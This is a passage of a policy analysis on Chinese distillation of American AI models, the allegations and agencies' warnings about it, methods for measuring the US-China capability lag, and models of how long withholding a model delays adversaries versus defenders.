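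The Shanghai Jiao Tong project shows how little data distillation can take. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies, and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model to assemble 10,750 examples in two languages. A frontier developer's training data, by contrast, runs to trillions of words. So few examples were enough only because Alibaba had already trained the model the researchers were improving, which is why distillation reduces a developer's need for chips but doesn't remove it.

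Distillation also works better for some skills than others. A student model can learn to write code from examples of good code, but a few thousand examples will not give it all of the teacher model's knowledge. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum on Chinese distillation that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals but sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

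### Why distillation does not carry a follower into the lead

The formula shows why a follower that only distils will stay behind. L is lowest when the student gives the teacher's answers, so the training never rewards an answer that is better than the teacher's. The follower also has to wait until the teacher is available, and by the time it has collected and trained on the answers, the leader is usually working on a better model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

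A model that began with distillation could still overtake its teacher. Its developer can keep only the teacher's best answers, use several teachers with different strengths, or improve the student afterwards through its own research. But that last step would require the developer's own ideas and computing power, which is why Amodei can treat distillation as a serious problem and still think that chips will determine who leads.

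Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones for years. Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and he infers that Chinese AI development rests largely on distillation. The inference is weak, because developers who read the leaders' papers and work with fewer chips might also trail by a fairly steady margin. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot show whether gains come from distillation or from China's own engineering.

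### The allegations and the replies

Anthropic made the largest single allegation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that they allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 44 days, from 22 April to 5 June. If every account was active throughout, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might use the model that much, so no single account would necessarily have looked suspicious.

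Anthropic had already made similar accusations against three other Chinese companies in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. SCSP and Just Security give the breakdown, in which "agentic" refers to work that a model carries out over many steps with software tools:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Skills allegedly targeted |
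|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, use of tools |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, evaluation of answers |

In a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. It also reported behaviour consistent with distillation by several other large Chinese developers and some university laboratories. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

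On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took up the accusation, naming the four companies in the table as well as StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

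The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee make the boldest version of this claim in a joint report of 20 November 2026. Its third finding begins, "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees add that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. That supply is ordinary commerce, which withholding a model would not affect. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

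Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter. The Chinese embassy dismissed the White House's April accusations as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A US official told Reuters that in private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. By September, China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

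Outsiders can check only part of this. The counts of exchanges and accounts, and the attribution to particular laboratories, come from the American companies' own records. SCSP describes both as allegations nobody has independently verified. The House committees had access to more information, but Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that they drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, so their finding partly repeats the agencies' conclusions and can't count as separate confirmation.

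The best public evidence that Chinese developers distil American models comes from their own publications. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for small Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. These papers don't confirm that developers used fraudulent accounts, but they make it hard to dismiss the whole accusation as slander.

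An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to MyJoyOnline. The known examples are modest. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to create artificial data for a system that classifies social media posts. Haiku was Anthropic's smallest model of its generation, so withholding the most capable American models would not have prevented this work, and a Chinese model could probably do the same job today.

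The evidence that distillation happens is much stronger than the evidence that it explains most of China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, let alone the only one. The House committees' finding goes further than the public evidence supports.

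### Published methods and theft

Methods are much easier to pass on than models. Toner observes that an important secret about training may fit in a single sentence, which a researcher can take to a new employer. For example, Chinese developers are using distillation, a technique that Google researchers published.

A rival that learns a method still needs chips to test it, data to train on and the practical experience to make it work. Restricting the release of a model does not stop rivals from learning methods, because a laboratory can keep a model on its own servers and still publish a paper on how it works. It can also release the weights without revealing the training method. Keeping methods from rivals would require restricting research papers, which is a different policy with its own harm to American science. Even complete silence about methods would not hide everything, because competitors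 can see from a new product what is possible.

A rival could also steal any of these things, including whole models. Toner estimates that a leading model's files take up several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to smuggle out. The known thefts have involved other information. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. In 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about AI, and hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American laboratories. Mahmood cites insiders who believe that foreign states regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known publicly confirmed cases as of December 2025.

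Restricting release may make theft more attractive. Lohn gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use in April 2026. He argued that because China could not try the model, it would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. He added that companies with such models hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. A thief who took a list would not need the model or the chips to run it. The risk of theft is a reason for a developer to improve its security before it withholds a dangerous model, but not a reason to publish the weights, which would give the thief most of what it wanted.

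### Why closed weights are not enough

Some people who cite China as a reason to oppose open weights accept companies selling access to the same models worldwide. Withholding the weights does offer some protection, because a rival gets only selected skills by distilling a model from its outputs, rather than the whole model. But rivals can still use the access they buy to collect those outputs. If Anthropic's figures are right, four Chinese companies collected about 45 million exchanges with a model whose weights were never public.

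Developers have tried to make it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers, with mixed results so far. They look for suspicious patterns of use, check customers' identities more carefully and share information about attacks. Anthropic is also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to Just Security. A Chinese developer may not need accounts if it can buy records of other people's conversations with the model. Martindale considers such purchases harder to stop than direct extraction.

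Toner warns that many of the available measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity, and that some could make American companies less competitive. Distillation may breach a company's terms of service, but Lohn finds it uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. Even so, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models could fall further behind.

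A developer could do more to limit distillation by offering a model only to vetted partners or by delaying its public sale. Distillation can begin as soon as a model goes on sale. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Holding a model back for three months would therefore delay direct distillation of it by about three months, although rivals could keep distilling its predecessors. Anthropic told the senators that distillation was helping China move towards the capabilities of Mythos Preview. That model was not on general sale at the time, so the operators were presumably querying other Claude models.

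The delay would also cost the developer money. American laboratories pay for their computing power partly with subscriptions and API fees, and most of their customers have no connection to China. A company that withheld its best model from all its customers for long enough could lose some of the revenue it needs to stay ahead.

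## How far behind Chinese AI is, and how this is measured

The argument's fourth premise, that restricting release would delay China by a useful amount of time, depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. Most estimates from the first half of 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. In July, one index placed a Chinese model within weeks of the frontier, but in a security test the same model could not complete a task that the best American models completed about half the time.

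### Computing a lag in months

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The first Chinese model to surpass it appeared in May 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, so the lag at that level of capability was 14 months. The same calculation works for any score s. If U(s) is the date on which an American model first reached the score and C(s) is the date on which a Chinese model did, then

lag(s) = C(s) − U(s),

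and averaging over many scores gives an overall lag.

This requires a scale that covers weak and strong models alike. Researchers build one from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

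p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Epoch AI applies a similar method to whole benchmarks to produce its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's published average runs over days instead of scores. For each day t, it takes the best Chinese score so far, c(t), and looks for the last day on which the best American score, u, was no more than one point higher. The lag on day t is the time since then:

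L(t) = t − max{t′ : u(t′) ≤ c(t) + 1}.

This lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly. In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April and was still unmatched, so the lag was eight months. Small revisions to the scores can change the lag a great deal. When Epoch AI re-estimated them in 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, came within a point of o3, which would have counted as a match.

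The two formulas can also give different answers for the same two countries on the same day. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. It beat GPT-5, which was then eight months old, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had become the first American model to pass 151.6 in November 2025. The gap was therefore eight months if measured by how long Chinese developers took to catch up with GPT-5, and five months if measured by how long ago an American model first passed Kimi K2.6's score.

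In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A laboratory deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast. Published estimates usually give the backward-looking gap, which tends to be shorter, so they may understate how long the follower would take to match a withheld model.

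### The main estimates

CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), studied hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Stanford University's annual AI Index measures the gap in leaderboard points instead of months, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

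| Evaluator | Comparison | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and best Chinese models | January 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and best open-weight models | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, in four fields | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
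| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, on cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | Leading American and Chinese models on a preference leaderboard | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |

The estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI repeatedly redrew its benchmark results at random and recalculated the scores. If the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these trials, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rose to six months.

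CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each 400-point increase on the scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would have had about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

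UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, it matched the best American models released four months earlier. The second test was to carry out a 32-step attack, from start to finish, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

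UK AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned against assuming that open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models depend heavily on the tests used. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found a similar lag of 2.2 months, while CAISI estimated eight months.

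Most of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate of the gap and CAISI's comes from hidden tests. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public benchmark, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. CAISI's PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, is not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On three public mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100.

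Public tests can also be too easy to separate strong models. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on one of the mathematics tests, slightly above Mythos Preview's 95.0, but on PortBench it scored 41.7 per cent, about half of Mythos Preview's 80.1. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had described it as roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Hidden tests are a better guide than public ones to how a model will handle unfamiliar work, but outsiders cannot check them, and CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result. As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, and included a hidden reasoning test from an independent foundation. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on that test, scoring 46 per cent against 79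 for GPT-5.5.

Stanford's 2.7 per cent gap measures popularity on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the one they prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points in March 2026, about 40 more than Dola-Seed-2.0, the highest-ranked Chinese model. If the points work like chess ratings, as is usual on such leaderboards, voters would prefer Claude's answer to Dola's about 56 per cent of the time. People asking everyday questions may see little difference between two models that differ greatly on hard tasks.

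The percentage means little because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent without changing any prediction about votes. The American lead on this measure was only 0.4 per cent in February 2025 and grew over the following year, so the trend does not support the talk of near-parity either.

Estimates also differ in which models they count. The lag of open models behind closed ones has sometimes been very different from the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. People often treat the two as the same because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones do not. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed by seven over almost the same period. Much of the difference is probably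 because the best open models used to be American.

None of these estimates fully accounts for American laboratories' unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company offered it to selected partners. Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public test results and says that its estimate of the lag between open and closed models may therefore be too short. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, which outsiders cannot measure either.

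### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. The announcement came 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), K3 had "all but erased" the American lead.

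| Test | Who ran it | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 benchmarks | Moonshot AI | Ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 | Fable 5 ahead on most |
| Artificial Analysis index | Independent | 57 | Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| Building web pages, judged by votes | Independent | First | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behind it |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Independent | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro was seven months old |
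| Taking full control of a browser component through a known flaw | UK and US governments | 0 of 41 cases | 20 of 41 on average for the best models |
| Attacking a simulated company network | UK and US governments | Step 17 of 32 on average | Step 28.5 on average for the best models |

Moonshot's 35 benchmarks favoured the model's strengths. As scaling01 points out, 24 of them tested vision or agentic work. None covered hacking, biology or very long documents. But Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked the model third in the world, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run faster, which is useful for developers who are short of chips.

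Judged by the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind. Using early results on other benchmarks, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for the model on Epoch AI's index, which would put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic work and short programming tasks. Epoch AI's method relies less on hand-picked weights and adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, so the longer estimate is probably the better measure of the gap in general ability.

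Kimi K3 had some success at hacking, despite the zero in the table. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 often got part of the way to a working attack, and its overall score of 32 per cent beat GLM-5.2's 24. It never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. In the simulated network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the two best American models. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

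The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the uneven results. This is plausible, since distillation teaches a model only what appears in another model's outputs. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so they would provide many good web pages to learn from but few working exploits. If so, those safeguards may be keeping dangerous skills from Chinese developers even while the models are sold to the public.

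The projected gap was longer. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index and extended the Chinese trend, which reached that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone reached it in late December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. These projections assume that past rates of progress continue.

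scaling01 also suspected that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier partly because American laboratories were holding back their strongest models, amid legal uncertainty about releasing them. Restrictions on release can therefore shorten the measured lag without any change in what Chinese developers can do. Someone who then cites the short lag as proof that restriction is pointless would be relying partly on an effect of restriction.

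### Measurements from October to December 2026

Stronger American models appeared that autumn. By 8 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points and GPT-6.2 Astra had 62, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The best Chinese models, MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, each had 47. American companies held the top ten places.

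In January the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model was 4 points, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so the two gaps are not comparable. Kimi K3, for example, scored 57 in July and 44 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*, which used a harder version of the index. The company introduced another version on 27 October. Hidden questions or answers now account for 60 per cent of the weight, up from 45, and four complex agentic tasks account for 55 per cent. In the new test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13, and most of the other open models scored under 10.

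The scores since 27 October all come from the same version, so they are better evidence of a trend. In about six weeks, the gap grew from 12 points to 18, as the best American score rose from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47.

These figures do not give a lag in months, which would require knowing when an American model was first good enough to score 47. Ahmed reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Other estimates showed the gap narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But the gap can be small on an index of easier tasks and large on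 harder ones, and the autumn's strongest American models came out after these estimates.

### What sets the pace

Computing power is the biggest American advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. According to a December estimate cited by Huxiu, OpenAI and Anthropic will each end 2026 with the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, five times as many as the AI research team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek.

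The United States also leads at the national level, hosting an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity, according to Hedlin. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. Neither condition held, so the true ratio should be lower.

If computing power were all that mattered, a tenfold disadvantage would probably have left Chinese developers much further behind. Followers can reach a given level with far less computation than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 six months after Grok 4's release, with little more than a hundredth of the training computation. The estimate of Grok 4's training computation is speculative. This is also an extreme case, because Epoch AI thinks xAI used its computing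 power inefficiently for that model.

Distillation accounts for some of the saving. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its reasoning model, R1. On a mathematics contest where R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training.

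Chinese developers have had enough material to benefit from distillation. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. But to reason well, a model also needs to learn from its own trial and error, and a follower has to pay for that training itself.

Distillation therefore probably shortens the lag, but nobody has measured by how much. scaling01 found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index rose faster than American ones from the autumn of 2025, and listed distillation as one possible reason. The other possible reasons were that catching up is easier than leading, that the index tests skills developers can easily train for, and that the comparison selected the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

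Copying published ideas also helps followers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months. But a follower has to spend perhaps three months training a model, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. American laboratories can also copy what Chinese developers publish.

More efficient methods have helped Chinese developers less than people often suppose. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan said that efficiency was much more central to Chinese research than to American research, largely out of necessity. One of Kimi K3's design features matched the usual design with 20 per cent less training computation, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. That gain is useful, but developers would need many like it to offset a tenfold shortage of computing power.

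Chinese models' price advantage has also weakened. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. By December, the American GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's newer GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

The United States probably has a slight advantage in talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, still about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. But Chinese laboratories clearly have excellent researchers, and DeepSeek's inventions have influenced the whole field, so a shortage of talent is not a convincing explanation for the lag.

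AI systems' own work on AI research may soon matter more than any of these other factors except chips. Anthropic's models led less than 1 per cent of the company's model research tasks in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to Huxiu. At OpenAI, the AI agents working for each researcher did about half a working day's work per day in May and 5.7 working days' work per day in October. A company with more chips and better models can run more agents, and more capable ones. Epoch AI warned in April that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

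### Whether the lag is growing

The lag shrank between 2023 and the middle of 2026. Chinese developers took 14 months to surpass GPT-4, about nine to surpass o3 and about eight to surpass GPT-5. UK AISI's figures for the lag in hacking also fell over the past year, and Kimi K3 brought the backward-looking gap to around five months.

The lag has probably grown since July, though the evidence is limited to one index over about six weeks. American companies happened to release several models close together in that period, and any lag looks worst just after the leader releases a model. Z.ai also gained 10 points on the same index with one new model in December, so Chinese progress has not stalled. But the larger computing gap, the action against distillation and the growing use of AI in research are all reasons to expect a longer lag. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow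 much within two or three years, and was less sure about the longer term, when China may make many more of its own chips.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For software work, scaling01 reports, it doubles about every four months. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is D months, the leader's time horizon exceeds the follower's by a factor of

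R = 2^(L/D).

With a doubling time of four months, a model four months behind has half the leader's time horizon, and a model eight months behind has a quarter. When the best American model can handle tasks that take a person 16 hours, a model eight months behind can handle tasks that take four. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same eight-month lag would mean a time horizon less than a sixth as long. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

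The ratio matters most when two countries use their models against each other or compete to do research faster. It matters less for dangers that arise once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to break into a poorly defended company by itself. Kimi K3 could already do that in July 2026, though unreliably, and anyone who has downloaded it will still have that ability even if American models improve further.

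## What a delay of a few months is worth

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no substitute for it. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model, distil one, buy access through a relay, or use an unpublished Chinese model. Volunteers who maintain free software have fewer options, so a restriction aimed at the intelligence service may delay the volunteers for longer. The argument's fourth premise is that restriction would delay China by a useful amount of time, and testing it requires asking whom a restriction delays as well as for how long.

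The length of the delay depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If it would have published the weights, Chinese developers would have had the model on the first day, so keeping the weights private delays them by however long they take to match it. If it would have sold access from its own servers, withholding the model denies China only what it would have gained from using and distilling the model. Nobody has measured that smaller delay.

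### Who finds a substitute first

Commey models the search for a substitute as a random wait. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries, such as states, find an adequate one at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. These rates are illustrative and do not come from data. The average wait is the inverse of the rate, or about 12.6 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders.

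The rates for separate routes to a substitute add together. Suppose the adversary would develop its own substitute at a rate of 0.60 per year and steal or distil one at a rate of 0.35 per year. Closing the second route would lengthen its average wait from 12.6 months to 20. But if the rate for its own development were 2.0 per year, closing the second route would add less than a month.

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time for which each has a substitute, giving later time less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, the expected total is

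A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

At ρ = 0.35, this comes to about 2.09 discounted years for the adversary and 1.90 for the defenders. If the developer released the model immediately, neither would have a head start. Restricting it creates one, which favours the adversary whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D.

That does not make release the better policy. Access from the start is worth 1/ρ, or about 2.86 discounted years, of which restriction takes 0.77 from the adversary and 0.95 from the defenders. The defenders lose more time, but the better policy depends on what each group would have done with it. In one of Commey's examples, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defenders, but the model is five times as useful to the adversary as to the defenders. After one year, releasing the model still adds more to the adversary's capability than to theirs. The comparison of access times also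 leaves out opportunists, such as petty criminals, who may have no substitute, and the lasting harm of being unable to recall the weights.

The answer can also change with the date. At time t, release adds q·e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability, where q is the model's usefulness to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that, without the release, the group would still have no substitute. In the baseline, q is 1.10 for the adversary and 0.95 for defenders. Release adds more to the adversary's capability for about the first seven months, and more to the defenders' after that. Two officials could accept all these numbers and still disagree about releasing the model if one feared a crisis within months and the other was planning for the next five years.

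Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. In practice, both often get the same substitute on the same day, because the leading Chinese models have open weights. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, an American hospital could download them as easily as the PLA could. Running the model is harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together, which an army can afford but a small hospital usually cannot. An adversary's head start therefore comes mainly from better hardware, from methods that lawful defenders cannot use, such as theft, and from Chinese models that their developers keep private.

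### The defender-first window

A developer can try to give defenders the head start by letting selected organisations use a model before its public release. Access alone protects nobody. The defenders have to find the flaws in their software and fix them before the adversary gets a substitute and before the window closes. If they finish this work at a rate of μ and the window lasts τ years, their chance of success is

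P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, so defenders need almost five months on average. Two lags from the previous section could serve as the adversary's average wait: seven months, the long-run average for Chinese models, and four months, Epoch AI's 2026 average for open-weight models. An average wait of seven months would make λ_S about 1.71, and one of four months would make it 3.

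| Adversary's wait for a substitute | Success with a 3-month window | Success with a 12-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 7 months on average | 39% | 58% |
| Random, 4 months on average | 34% | 45% |
| Exactly 7 months | 46% | 77% |
| Exactly 4 months | 46% | 57% |

These figures only illustrate how the formula works. A measured lag is the time some Chinese developer took to release a model about as good overall, whereas λ_S describes how soon a particular adversary could get a model adequate for a particular purpose, by any route. Commey lists this waiting time among six quantities that nobody has yet measured. Assuming random waits also makes a substitute as likely to arrive in the first month as in the seventh, which is unrealistic for a rival that has to train its own model. The last two rows of the table drop that assumption, and the defenders' chances improve.

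With random waits, even an endless window would succeed only 59 or 45 per cent of the time, so extending it beyond a year adds almost nothing. Working faster helps more. With an average wait of seven months, doubling the defenders' rate of work would raise a three-month window's chance of success from 39 to 61 per cent, slightly more than quadrupling its length would.

### How defenders used early access in 2026

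In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that defenders could use it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, reports that more than 10,000 serious flaws were found in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Free software, which much of the internet depends on, fared worse. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without the details.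 Many of the reports were recent, which explains some of the shortfall.

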